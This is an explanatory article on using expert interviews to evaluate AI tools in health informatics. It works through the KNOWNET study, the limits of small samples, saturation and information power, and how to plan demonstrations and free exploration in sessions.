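# Expert interviews as a way to evaluate AI tools in health informatics

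## What an expert interview evaluation is and when it is used

In an expert interview evaluation, a domain expert uses an AI tool and then answers an interviewer's questions about it. The expert has professional knowledge of the tool's subject and may be a clinician, pharmacist or health informatician. Developers in health informatics commonly use this method to find out whether their tools work, such as those that answer questions about medicines, suggest diagnoses or help a clinician read a patient's record. They usually interview a handful of experts, one at a time, and report what the experts said about the tool's accuracy, its ease of use and how far they would trust it.

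### The parts of a session

A typical session lasts about an hour and has four parts. The interviewer first introduces the project and the tool, then demonstrates the tool on one or two prepared cases while the expert watches and asks questions. Next, the expert explores the tool freely, trying it on questions or cases they choose. During this part the expert usually thinks aloud, saying their thoughts as they occur without stopping to explain them. Psychologists developed this technique to study how people solve problems. The session ends with a semi-structured interview. Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, distinguishes this from a structured interview, in which the interviewer fixes the questions and their order in advance. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares only the key questions and can reorder them or add new ones in response to what the expert says.

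Developers vary this scheme. *VeriLLMed* (2026) describes a tool for finding recurrent errors in the reasoning of medical large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text). Six outside experts each had a 15-minute introduction, 10 minutes of free exploration, 20 minutes for five set tasks, 5 minutes to organize their observations and a 10-minute interview. *CaseMaster* (2026) describes a tool that trains students to present patient cases orally. Five medical educators each took part for 45 minutes, including 20 minutes of thinking aloud while they worked through two patient cases.

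An expert interview evaluation combines two older methods, usability testing and expert review. In usability testing, researchers watch people use a product and note where they hesitate or go wrong. In an expert review, someone with relevant expertise examines a design and judges it. Expert reviews were already established in human-computer interaction research when Tory and Möller (2005), in *Evaluating visualizations*, discussed using them on visualization tools, which display data graphically. They noted that such methods need fewer participants than controlled experiments and tend to produce qualitative results. Visualization researchers still run many of the evaluations that combine usability testing and expert review, including evaluations of health tools.

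### The KNOWNET study

*KNOWNET* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name and an evaluation that has all four parts. The team, at the University of Minnesota, designed the tool for medical researchers, health science students and patient advocates, and tried it out on dietary supplements, a subject full of exaggerated claims. The tool connects GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network of entities, such as drugs and diseases, and the relations between them. Members of the team had earlier extracted this graph from the literature on Alzheimer's disease and its non-drug treatments. It has 162,212 entities and 1,017,284 relations.

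When a user types a question, GPT-4 answers it and marks the entities in its answer and the relation between them, such as fish oil *contains* omega-3 fatty acids. KNOWNET then looks for the same pair of entities in the graph. It labels the statement "support" if the graph has the same relation, "relevant" if the graph has a similar relation or connects the two entities only through a third, and "unsure" otherwise. Clicking the label opens a list of the papers it is based on. The tool also suggests further questions and draws a network diagram that grows as the user continues.

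In the first of the evaluation's two stages, three domain experts who had co-written the paper ran 15 use cases, each a series of exchanges about one question. In one, the user asked whether procaine, a local anaesthetic, can slow Alzheimer's disease. GPT-4 replied that it may, and KNOWNET labelled the statement "support" based on a link in the graph marked "prevents". The paper's rules seem to call for "relevant" instead, since they use slowing and preventing a disease as the example of relations that are similar but not identical.

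Another case concerned rivastigmine, a prescription drug for dementia. According to GPT-4's answer, doctors also use it for the dementia of Parkinson's disease. The graph linked the two only indirectly, through Alzheimer's disease. The user decided that this path verified nothing and took the result as a sign that GPT-4 might be wrong. In fact, rivastigmine is an approved treatment for Parkinson's disease dementia, so GPT-4's answer was correct and the graph was incomplete. The paper does warn that a relation missing from the graph may still be true. In the third case reported at length, a user started from supplements that might slow Alzheimer's disease and followed the tool's suggested questions to omega-3 fatty acids and vitamin E.

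The 15 cases also exposed faults. The tool could fail to match loosely worded terms. When GPT-4 wrote "Ginkgo biloba" but the graph's evidence was for "Ginkgo biloba extract", the tool rated the statement "unsure". It also did badly on facts too obvious for research papers to spell out, and rated the statement that fish oil is rich in omega-3 only "relevant". GPT-4 often hedged and occasionally refused to answer. Because the tool checked only the most important relation in each sentence, it could miss others that mattered.

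Two outside experts came next. One was a research scientist in medical informatics with a PhD and eight years' experience in pharmacy and patient-record data. The other was a doctoral candidate in health informatics with a medical degree and four years of research experience. Each session took about 60 minutes:

| Part | Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 10 | Background to the project and a tour of the tool's functions |
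| Prepared cases | 20 | The rivastigmine and omega-3 cases, with GPT-4's own answers to the same questions for comparison; the experts could interrupt |
| Free exploration | 15 | The experts used the tool and thought aloud while the team took notes |
| Discussion | 15 | Accuracy of the information, clarity of explanations, relevance of responses and recommendations, coverage of essential topics, ease of use |

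Both experts found KNOWNET easy to use without help, and the research scientist said that its features "basically have no learning curve involved". Both normally turn to evidence-based sources such as UpToDate, a clinical reference service, and the research scientist rarely used GPT instead because of doubts about its accuracy. They said that a tool that attached literature to its answers could greatly change their view of using AI in their work. They also preferred KNOWNET to GPT-4 alone. When asked what can make Alzheimer's disease worse, GPT-4 listed more than ten factors, while KNOWNET tended to keep to the two or three most important. The doctoral candidate found GPT-4's tentative phrasing "less useful" for making decisions. Their suggested changes included letting users load their own knowledge graph, adding a way to rate a graph's quality, and adding a control over the length of answers.

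These remarks should be interpreted with care. Accuracy was the first discussion topic, yet the paper includes no judgement by either expert on whether any particular answer was correct. Coverage was also a topic, and a shorter list of factors is easier to read but may leave out something essential. The complaint about tentative phrasing applies to KNOWNET too, since GPT-4 writes its text. In the omega-3 case, which both experts saw, KNOWNET answered that vitamin E "has been studied for its potential" to slow cognitive decline, which is almost exactly the wording the doctoral candidate objected to in GPT-4's answer.

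Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little user data to assess the whole system, or components such as the matching, quantitatively. They also acknowledge restricted perspectives and limited generalizability, and plan studies with more participants and with logs of what users do. They still conclude that the use cases and interviews demonstrate the tool's effectiveness and usability. There is some direct evidence of usability, since two people who had not built the tool managed to work with it after a half-hour introduction. But the study did not measure effectiveness, if that means helping people reach correct conclusions about supplements.

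### Accuracy, usability, trust and reliance

Accuracy is the degree to which a tool's output is correct. To measure it, researchers need a reference standard, an answer they accept as correct and score the output against. For example, the model that two experts examined in *VeriLLMed* had an accuracy of 81.5% on a benchmark of medical questions that come with correct answers. Reference standards can also help human judges. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians scored an AI system's analyses of patient cases on a screen that showed its diagnoses and treatment plans beside reference answers. The outside experts in the KNOWNET study had no reference standard, and the rivastigmine case shows why the knowledge graph could not serve as one.

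Usability is how easily people can operate a tool to do what they want. An accurate tool can still be hard to use, so some studies evaluate usability separately from accuracy. In *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to evaluate both the answer quality and the preliminary usability of a more recent tool of the same type as KNOWNET. Usability is commonly measured with the System Usability Scale (SUS), a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics gave a decision-support tool a mean score of 63.91, which its developers call marginally acceptable. The clinicians found the tool fairly easy to learn, but many thought it needlessly complex and cumbersome,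 problems that an interviewer who asked only about ease of learning could have missed.

Stated trust is how far people say they trust a tool, and reliance is whether they accept, check or reject its output. The KNOWNET experts were stating conditional trust when they said that literature links could change their view of AI tools. The user who opened the path behind the rivastigmine statement and came away doubting it, although it was true, was showing reliance. Stated trust is much easier to collect. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) covers user studies of AI systems that explain their predictions to clinicians or patients. Its table of the qualities that researchers examined lists 29 studies under trust and two under reliance. The review defines reliance somewhat differently, as a willingness to hand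 control of a task to the machine, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain under a different definition.

In a controlled evaluation, researchers compare a tool with an alternative under conditions they set in advance, and measure the outcomes. To evaluate KNOWNET this way, they could ask pharmacists the same questions about supplements, have some use KNOWNET and others GPT-4 alone, and score the answers against a reference standard. *CaseMaster* reports a controlled study, followed by sessions in which the five educators assessed matters that students might not notice, such as whether the language model's help was appropriate.

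### Three uses of interviews

Developers use interviews at different points in a project, and the evidence they need depends on the purpose. Before a tool exists, they interview people to gather requirements. For *HealthGenie* (2025), a dietary guidance tool that also joins a language model to a knowledge graph, the developers asked participants how they look for health information. Most preferred a mixture of graphics and text, but one preferred plain text and another worried that graphs alone would lack detail. Yan and colleagues took their requirements from published research and from three domain experts on their own team, who met weekly with the rest of the team to refine the design and test the tool. The same three experts later ran the 15 use cases. Those cases revealed real faults and can show that KNOWNET does what its makers wanted, but they are weak evidence of whether other people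 want the same things.

Once a prototype exists, developers can use interviews for formative evaluation, which aims to find faults and improve a tool still in development. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), which compared a conversational assistant with a conventional dashboard, used interviews this way. One of the researchers spoke with each of three participants for about twenty minutes, using a script as a checklist of topics. They discussed points of friction and what either interface would need before clinicians could use it in practice.

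The third use is to support a claim that the tool works. This is summative evaluation, which aims to establish how well a finished tool performs. Khayat, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics*, argue that summative and formative evaluation differ in the evaluator's intention rather than in the method or the stage of the project, and that researchers have often used formative methods to prove usefulness. Interviews are an example. *EMINDS* (2025) says that its interviews with four experts, about a tool for mental health research, were meant to assess the system's usability and effectiveness, and *VeriLLMed* gives the same purpose in nearly the same words. *VeriLLMed* cautions that two walkthroughs by experts who had helped to design the tool are not controlled studies of effectiveness, but it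 attaches no such caution to the interviews.

A single session is often used both to find faults in a tool and to judge whether it is effective, as it was for KNOWNET, but the two purposes require very different evidence. One expert is enough to reveal a fault. When one participant in the *VeriLLMed* interviews had trouble finding an item in a crowded view, the developers could act on that whatever the other five thought. But if six experts agree that a tool is effective, that is still only their opinion.

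Formative interviews are more useful early, since late advice is hard to act on. Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, found that in 19 of 24 design studies, the designers of clinical AI tools consulted clinicians mostly at later stages. In the other five, they sought clinicians' views throughout.

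### How common the method is

The best counts of evaluation methods come from visual analytics, the branch of visualization research that combines automated analysis with interactive displays. Zhang analysed 230 papers on such systems from the field's three major conferences between 2007 and 2021. About 48% used case studies, in which researchers describe how users worked through a real problem with the system, and about 32% used interviews. Fewer than 7% used experiments. Researchers often combine interviews with case studies, so the first two figures overlap.

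Smaller surveys have found similar results. Khayat and colleagues classified 182 evaluations from 2017 and 2018 and found that 37% were case studies, typically with domain experts, while under 8% measured how well users performed. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 papers from a 2021 conference. In 22, researchers observed an average of 4.7 participants working with the system. In five, they only demonstrated the system and asked for opinions, sometimes after letting people explore it freely. Three reported controlled experiments, with an average of 18 participants. The KNOWNET sessions, which used prepared cases and a short period of free exploration, are a borderline case between observation and demonstration.

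One reason to choose interviews over an experiment is that analysts tend to have vague goals and work in different ways. Zhang points out that if an experiment makes them all follow the same steps, some may be unable to finish the task. Another reason is the lack of a comparable tool. The developers of *TBSSvis* (2020), a statistical tool from outside health care, interviewed five experts because no comparable tool existed for a quantitative evaluation. This reason applies less to KNOWNET, whose developers could compare it with GPT-4 and showed GPT-4's answers to their experts.

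Health research on explainable AI relies more on quantitative methods. Of the 82 user studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 41 were purely quantitative, 31 mixed quantitative and qualitative methods, and 10 were purely qualitative. Interviews were by far the most common qualitative method. The purely qualitative studies had 2 to 21 participants, so an evaluation like KNOWNET's, with two outside experts, is at the bottom of that range.

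## Choosing the experts and deciding how many to interview

An expert in an interview evaluation can be a future user of the tool, a judge of its content or an informant about practice. Future users would operate the tool in their own work, and watching them supports findings about usability and whether the tool fits into a working day. Judges of content know the subject well enough to recognise wrong or incomplete answers, so they support findings about errors. Informants describe how people do the work now, including what they look up and where they lose time. Their accounts support findings about what a tool should do, but not about the tool itself, which the informants may never have used.

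One person can fill several roles, but in decision support the roles of user and judge often conflict. For example, a tool that suggests rare diagnoses is for doctors who would not have thought of them, so the doctors who need it most are poorly placed to judge whether its suggestions are right.

SATURN, a German project to help general practitioners (GPs) diagnose unclear and rare diseases, shows how experts can fill different roles. *Requirements analysis for an AI-based clinical decision support system for general practitioners* describes how five GPs first acted as informants. Researchers interviewed them about what they do when a diagnosis is uncertain, then held a workshop on the tasks an ideal tool should support. *Evaluating the Prototype of a Clinical Decision Support System in Primary Care* (Köhler, Holtz et al., 2025) reports that the same five later tried the prototype as future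 users. An endocrinologist checked that the test case, a patient with Graves disease (an autoimmune thyroid disease), was plausible. Nobody judged the tool's diagnoses, because the team had not yet connected the AI modules and the screen showed stored sample data. One GP's praise for the percentage beside each suggested diagnosis therefore concerns only the display.

*TBSSvis* supports a statistical technique that separates mixed signals, for example to isolate a fetus's heartbeat in the mother's electrocardiogram. The five people who tested the tool all held doctorates in mathematics or statistics and matched the developers' description of the intended user. They could say whether the tool made it easier to compare results. As the developers acknowledge, they were not experts in the fields that the data came from, so they could offer no deep insight into the data.

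### Background, payment and independence

An expert's role determines how senior and specialised they should be. An expert who judges content needs a closely matching speciality and enough experience to notice what an answer leaves out. An expert interviewed as a future user should be typical of the people who will use the tool, which may mean someone quite junior. SATURN's GPs had between 2 and 10 years in general practice, which is a sensible range. But one focused on rare diseases and another was a diabetologist and kidney specialist, so both may have found the prototype's subject more familiar than an ordinary GP would.

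Familiarity with technology matters in a similar way. All five SATURN GPs were interested in digital topics, and enthusiasts may tolerate problems that would make a busy colleague give up. The *TBSSvis* participants described their experience with visualization as basic, and some struggled with chart types that visualization researchers consider common. The developers were unlikely to learn this from their own colleagues. For an AI tool, it makes sense to recruit at least some people who rarely use chatbots, and to ask every participant how often they use them.

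Payment also affects who takes part. The SATURN GPs received €150 for sessions of 37 to 56 minutes. The *TBSSvis* participants received nothing for two interviews, which lasted two and a half hours and one hour. People who give that much time for free are likely to be interested in the project or friendly with its authors. Payment helps to recruit others. It may also make some participants feel obliged to be positive, so the fee should be the same whatever they say, and the interviewer should tell them so.

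Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *TBSSvis* describes its five experts as external to the project. None had worked on the design or depended on an author financially, professionally or personally. But all five had previously collaborated with the paper's co-authors, and in a narrow specialism there may be few other people to ask. Their approval is still difficult to interpret. They all said they enjoyed the tool and agreed that it had clear advantages over RStudio, the programming environment they normally use. The paper reports that no participant explicitly mentioned one basic disadvantage, which is that RStudio allows more flexible and specialised computations. Perhaps it seemed too obvious to mention, or perhaps nobody wanted to be discouraging. The second interview asked the same five people to confirm that the developers had acted on their feedback, so they were partly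 judging their own suggestions. The paper nevertheless lists "confirmation of the effectiveness of our design" among its contributions.

SATURN had a related problem. Its developers had built many of the five GPs' ideas into the prototype, which Köhler and colleagues acknowledge could have biased the evaluation. Their conclusion that the prototype largely meets the participants' requirements is close to circular, since the participants had supplied those requirements. As a useful precaution, researchers from outside the development team ran and analysed the sessions. Another is that the next test will involve ten GPs, five of them new to the tool, which will also allow a comparison between new and experienced users.

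Teams can use collaborators to look for faults in the tool. A fault is just as real when a collaborator finds it, and people who know what the developers intended can be good at spotting where the tool falls short of that. But collaborators may praise a tool because of their ties to the project, so teams should rely on experts without such ties for any favourable claim. They should also state each expert's connection to the team.

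### Discovery of usability problems

Researchers mainly justify small samples by the share of usability problems they expect participants to find, the saturation of themes, or information power. One study can need more than one of these justifications. In *Use, Usability, and Experience Testing of a Digital Health Intervention*, Lightfoot, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) evaluated an online programme for people with chronic kidney disease. They aimed for 5 think-aloud participants because they expected 5 to identify 80% of usability problems. They also aimed for 20 to 30 semi-structured interviews, based on information power and available resources. They ended up with 6 think-aloud participants and 27 interviews. The participants were patients, but the same reasoning applies to clinicians.

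The 80% figure comes from a simple formula. Suppose that a participant has probability *p* of running into a particular problem. The participant then misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If participants work independently, two of them both miss it with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them meets the problem is therefore

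1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If every problem has the same *p*, this is also the share of all the problems that *n* participants will find on average.

In 1993 the usability researchers Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer reported that *p*, the chance that one participant finds a given problem, averaged 0.31 over several studies. At that value, the chance that five participants all miss a problem is 0.69⁵, or 0.16, so five participants find 84% of the problems, which is the origin of the popular advice that five users are enough. Two participants, the number of outside experts in the KNOWNET study, find 52%. If *p* is 0.10, five find only 41% and two find 19%, and it takes 16 to pass 80%.

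| Chance *p* that one participant meets a problem | 2 participants | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 for every problem | 52% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.10 for every problem | 19% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.50 for half the problems, 0.12 for the rest | 49% | 72% | 86% | 96% |

Nobody knows *p* before the sessions. It depends on the tool, the tasks and the participants, and Nielsen and Landauer found that it varied widely from study to study. It also differs between problems in the same tool. Almost everyone will have trouble with a badly labelled button on the first screen, but a wrong unit for one drug will show up only if someone enters that drug. The last row of the table includes such differences. The average *p* is still 0.31, but five participants find 72% of the problems instead of 84%, because they keep finding the same obvious ones. Free exploration probably lowers *p* further,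 since each expert visits different parts of the tool.

Even when the average is right, a particular group of five may find far fewer problems, and a team that runs five sessions cannot know whether it has such a group. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users on one system and then drew random groups from them. Groups of five found about 85% of the problems on average, very close to the formula's prediction for *p* = 0.31, but some found 99% and others only 55%. The worst group of 10 found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

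### Saturation of themes

The discovery formula concerns faults, but researchers who want to know what experts think more often rely on saturation, the point at which further interviews produce nothing new. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, measured when this happened in 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV in Ghana and Nigeria. They tracked codes, the labels analysts give to passages that express a particular idea. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73%) had appeared after 6 interviews and 100 (92%) after 12. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more, so the first 12 interviews had produced 88% of the final 114 codes. Common ideas appeared sooner. Of the 36 codes that applied to the most interviews, 34 had appeared after the first six.

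These women had much in common, and the interviewers asked them all the same questions in the same order. Later work points to a similar range under similar conditions. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles and found that studies testing saturation on real interviews usually reached it after 9 to 17, particularly where the participants were alike and the aim was narrow. One study they reviewed, on how doctors manage sore throats without antibiotics, reached saturation at 14 interviews, though that was its whole sample. A study of medical students' attitudes to psychotherapy reached it after five interviews in their original order, but after eight when the researchers shuffled them.

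Understanding an idea also takes more interviews than hearing it once. In a study of why patients stay in HIV care, 9 interviews produced 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand what the issues meant to the participants. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) gives similar guidelines of 9 interviews to find themes and 24 to understand their meaning.

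If one expert in five would raise a certain concern, the discovery formula gives a 36% chance of hearing it at least once with two experts, 67% with five and 93% with twelve. Simulations in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) showed that the average probability of observing a code affects the sample size needed more than the number of codes does. Anything that lowers this probability raises the number of interviews needed. Examples in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* are loosely structured questions and participants who know less about the topic.

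Researchers may also need fewer interviews when the interviewees are experts. Guest and colleagues discuss a calculation by Romney, Batchelder and Weller that as few as four people can give very accurate information about knowledge they share, if they are highly competent in the subject. This is encouraging for interviews with informants, since pharmacists in one hospital probably know how it checks prescriptions. It is less useful when researchers want opinions of a new tool, because the experts have no shared knowledge of it yet.

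Researchers often claim saturation without showing it. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 years of interview studies in health journals. According to Hennink and Kaiser, most articles gave no reason for their sample size, and none of those that cited saturation supported the claim with a procedure from the study itself. Vasileiou and colleagues also describe a rule from Francis and colleagues that makes the claim checkable. Researchers decide in advance on a first batch of, say, ten interviews, and then continue until a set number, say three, bring no new themes.

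### Information power

Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016), in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*, object that saturation belongs to one particular method of analysis and that researchers apply the term inconsistently. They suggest asking how much relevant information the sample holds, which they call its information power. The more it holds, the fewer participants a study needs. Five things affect the number:

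| | Fewer participants | More participants |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the study | Narrow | Broad |
| Participants' experience | Highly specific to the aim | Less specific |
| Established theory | Guides the study | Absent |
| Interview dialogue | Strong and focused | Weak or vague |
| Analysis | Depth within a few cases | Comparison across cases |

Expert interview evaluations usually have a narrow aim, because they concern one tool, and participants who know the subject. Both reduce the number of experts needed. The quality of the dialogue is harder to predict. Malterud and colleagues warn that an interviewer who never challenges a participant may learn only what was already known, and a developer interviewing a former colleague about a tool the developer built could easily make this mistake. Most evaluations also compare what different experts said, which raises the number needed.

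The weakness of information power is that it does not yield a sample size, and Malterud and colleagues say it is not a checklist for calculating one. In their worked example, an imaginary doctoral project on how patients look after diabetic foot ulcers, they suggest that six to ten participants might be enough, and settle provisionally on ten because the student is a novice. Lightfoot and colleagues cited the same idea for their 20 to 30. Information power can therefore justify almost any sample size unless researchers explain their reasoning. *What do editors of medical journals think about opportunities and barriers*, an interview study about plain language summaries, is a good model because it includes a table applying each consideration to its own sample.

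### Two samples of five

SATURN's results suggest that five sessions can find many usability problems but probably miss others. Köhler and colleagues list 38 problems, excluding software bugs and suggestions for new functions, with the number of GPs who met each one. All five GPs failed to find laboratory values under their usual abbreviations, and four could not enter a symptom that was missing from the list. But 24 of the 38 problems came up with only one GP each, and some of these were not trivial. For example, one GP noticed that the medication form had no entry for a night-time dose.

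The table lists 65 encounters with a problem out of a possible 190 (38 problems times five GPs), so *p* is about 0.34. The formula then implies that the five GPs found 88% of the problems. This estimate is too high because the 190 leaves out every problem that no GP met. The average GP met 13 problems, about five of which no other GP met, so a sixth GP would probably have added several new problems. Köhler and colleagues claim only that a group of this size can recognise recurring problems, which their data support. They considered five people too few for an overall score on the System Usability Scale and reported the answers to each item instead.

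Sunchu, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot feasibility study of human-centered design for cirrhosis care*, also tested their tool with five people. SMARTLiver is a decision-support application for patients with cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver, that gathers a patient's scattered records in one place and turns clinical guidelines into tasks. The participants were two nurses, a medical assistant, a physician assistant and a physician. The researchers chose this mix so that the nurses could comment on care coordination, the medical assistant on data entry, and the physician on specialist decisions, and they argue that it made the feedback more generalizable.

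The mix makes the feedback broader, since people in different jobs use different parts of the tool. But it also leaves fewer participants who can find a problem specific to one job. If a problem affects only physicians, only one participant could encounter it, and at *p* = 0.31 the chance of finding it is 31%. For a problem that affects only nurses, it is 52%. The sample is even less adequate for studying opinions. *Qualitative methods are epidemiologic methods* suggests starting with 10 to 12 interviewees from each job group when the type of job matters to the research question, which would be 40 to 48 people for four jobs. Interviewing one physician cannot show whether other physicians share that physician's opinions.

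The sessions were still useful. For instance, the team standardised date formats after participants complained that they were inconsistent. Sunchu and colleagues admit that they cannot predict from five people at one site whether clinicians elsewhere will adopt the tool. Yet they also conclude that healthcare IT "has been solving the wrong problem" by investing in complex algorithms when clinicians mainly need their data in one place. This claim about a whole field rests largely on favourable ratings from those five people, who had no algorithmically complex tool to compare with SMARTLiver.

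### Choosing a number from the claim

It makes sense to write down the claim first, then work out which experts could support it and how many to interview. The numbers below are rough minimums based on the evidence above.

| Claim | Who can support it | How many |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has this fault | A future user, or a judge of content if the fault is a wrong answer | One |
| We have found most of the faults that these users commonly meet | Future users who do the same job | Five for each job, then another round after repairs; ten or more if a missed fault could harm a patient |
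| This is how people do the work at present | Competent informants | Four or five in each workplace |
| These are the main views of this profession on the tool | Members of the profession without ties to the team | 9 to 17, counted separately for each profession |
| Most clinicians would approve of the tool | A random sample of clinicians | A survey, not interviews |
| The tool is accurate, or improves decisions | Measurement against a reference standard, or a controlled evaluation | Depends on the number of outputs or on the design, not on the number of interviews |

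Unanimous approval is especially easy to overinterpret. If only 55% of all clinicians would approve of a tool, five picked at random would still all approve about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If 80% would approve, all five would do so about a third of the time. Unanimous approval from five people therefore shows little more than that at least about half of clinicians would approve. The evidence is weaker still because participants are usually volunteers, and often acquaintances, rather than a random sample.

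A study that makes several claims needs enough experts to support the most demanding one. If the team cannot recruit that many, it should narrow that claim, for example to the faults its experts encountered.

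## Planning the session: demonstration, prepared cases and free exploration

A team should also plan the hour or so it has with each expert around the claim it wants to make. The expert spends that time learning the tool, working through prepared cases, exploring freely and talking. Developers of health tools have divided the time in very different ways.

### Real timetables

Assor and Fekete (2025), in *Understanding Expert Exploration in EHR Visualization Tools*, planned sessions of about 90 minutes for ParcoursVis, which draws the routes patients take through emergency departments or courses of treatment. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *CarePre*, spent about 90 minutes with each of three senior physicians, who tried a tool that predicts diseases from a patient's record. Jung, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a Visual Analytics Tool to Support Data Analysis Tasks*, tested Maum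 Health Analytics, which helps researchers study data from an app for people with depressive symptoms. By comparison, the sessions for *CaseMaster* lasted 45 minutes.

| Tool | Introduction and demonstration (minutes) | Set tasks or cases | Free exploration | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParcoursVis | 10, after a 2-minute video sent in advance | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| CarePre | 30 | Offered as a guide only | About 60, shared with the interview | See left |
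| Maum Health Analytics | Brief | 30 | None | 60 to 90 |
| CaseMaster | About 10 | 20 | None | 15 |

The ParcoursVis sessions have the longest exploration, at 40 minutes, because Assor and Fekete wanted to know what experts would discover in the data. Afterwards, the interviewer and the expert reword the discoveries together. The expert then rates how sure they are of each one, how much it matters to their profession and whether it could change practice. In a second stage, two senior emergency physicians who took no part in the sessions review the list. This is a good use of exploration time because it produces statements that others can check.

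Jung and colleagues did almost the opposite. Their 15 participants worked in five teams on a clickable mock-up in which only predefined functions responded, then talked for up to an hour and a half. This format suited one of their aims, which was to learn whether the tool covers the right analysis tasks. It is a weaker basis for judging the tool itself, because participants could try only what the designers had prepared.

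Interviews also easily run long. *Semi-structured interview guide*, a script for testing a tool that predicts suicidal thoughts, has 30 numbered questions after the demonstration and the test. At two minutes each, they would take an hour. A team with 15 minutes for discussion can expect to cover five or six questions properly.

Most session timetables allow too little time for participants to learn the tool. Assor and Fekete tried their plan on two emergency physicians and found that asking them to explore straight after the introduction was "too abrupt", because they needed more time to get used to the interface and the data. The next version will have a training session, then a separate exploration session days or weeks later. A tool with a single question box, such as KNOWNET, is quicker to learn. The 15 minutes of exploration in its evaluation may be enough for participants to learn how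 to operate it, but probably not to learn when its answers are wrong.

The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommends a similar gap in its 2016 guidance on human factors testing, which covers the final tests of whether people can use a device safely. Because people forget part of their training, the guidance suggests waiting from an hour to a day or more before testing them. It also says that participants should get the same training as real users, or none if real users will get none. An interview evaluation of a prototype does not have to meet this standard, but the standard shows how far a half-hour private demonstration by the developer is from ordinary use.

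### What a demonstration changes

A demonstration shows participants how to navigate the tool. In the script for the suicide-risk tool, the interviewer logs in, clicks on a patient, opens the page on suicidal thoughts and behaviours, and tells the participant that this is the page to explore. The interviewer then gives the participant a login and asks them to check how a few patients are doing on that measure. The participant has already seen every click they need, so the session can show whether they understand the predictions, but gives little evidence of whether they would have found them on their own.

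Whoever gives the demonstration usually picks the cases too. Jung and colleagues say they chose scenarios with enough data "to showcase the results completely". They had also kept only the 173 of the app's 529 users who had recorded their symptoms at least twice, two to four weeks apart. Both choices are understandable for a prototype, but an analyst with a new app will often have sparse data, and the participants never saw how the tool looks then. Since nothing went wrong in the scenarios, the team also dropped the two items on recovering from errors from the usability questionnaire. The resulting score was within the normal range for real systems, but it doesn't reflect how hard it is to recover from errors.

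Finally, a demonstration hides how hard it is to start using a tool alone. Even after half an hour with the developers, the CarePre physicians called one of its main displays complex and said it took time to learn. They would surely have found it harder without help, though nobody knows by how much. If users will receive a tool as a link in an email, it is more important to find out how they manage without help.

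A demonstration can affect trust as well. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 116 people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, with labels that participants believed came from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first. Among people who had studied entomology, those who saw the errors first trusted the system less on average, and only 8 of 27 reported even a slight increase in trust when it improved. Those who saw correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. The order made no significant difference to novices, who trusted the system throughout.

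A demonstration made up of two or three successes resembles the second condition. The entomology result is mildly reassuring, because people with relevant knowledge did adjust when they met errors, but they met 21 of them. If a drug-information tool gives one wrong answer in ten and an expert asks it six questions, the chance that all six answers are right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. More than half of such experts would see only successes, both in the demonstration and in their own use.

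Experts who meet an error may not recognise it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with an AI assistant that was always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. The participants were students discussing questions that people often get wrong, and a pharmacist asking about a familiar drug is better placed to spot an error. But people mostly need a literature tool for questions they cannot already answer, and in free exploration nobody tells them whether the answer was right. It helps to leave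 a few minutes for the expert to check at least one answer in the reference source they normally use.

### Better ways to introduce the tool

One remedy is to let the expert try the tool before the demonstration. Five to eight minutes are enough to see whether they know where to begin, what they type and how they interpret the first answer. However, the expert may start with a failure, which the entomology experiment suggests could lower their trust for the rest of the session, so the interviewer should record stated trust more than once. A team also has to choose between this first attempt and sending an explanatory video beforehand, as Assor and Fekete do.

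The demonstration can include a failure. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing correct and incorrect outputs together at the start, so that experts' first impression reflects the range of what the system does, although they have not tested this. One wrong answer alongside two or three right ones, with a short explanation of how to spot the error, seems reasonable. The wrong answer should be a real error the tool has made, and not a trivial one.

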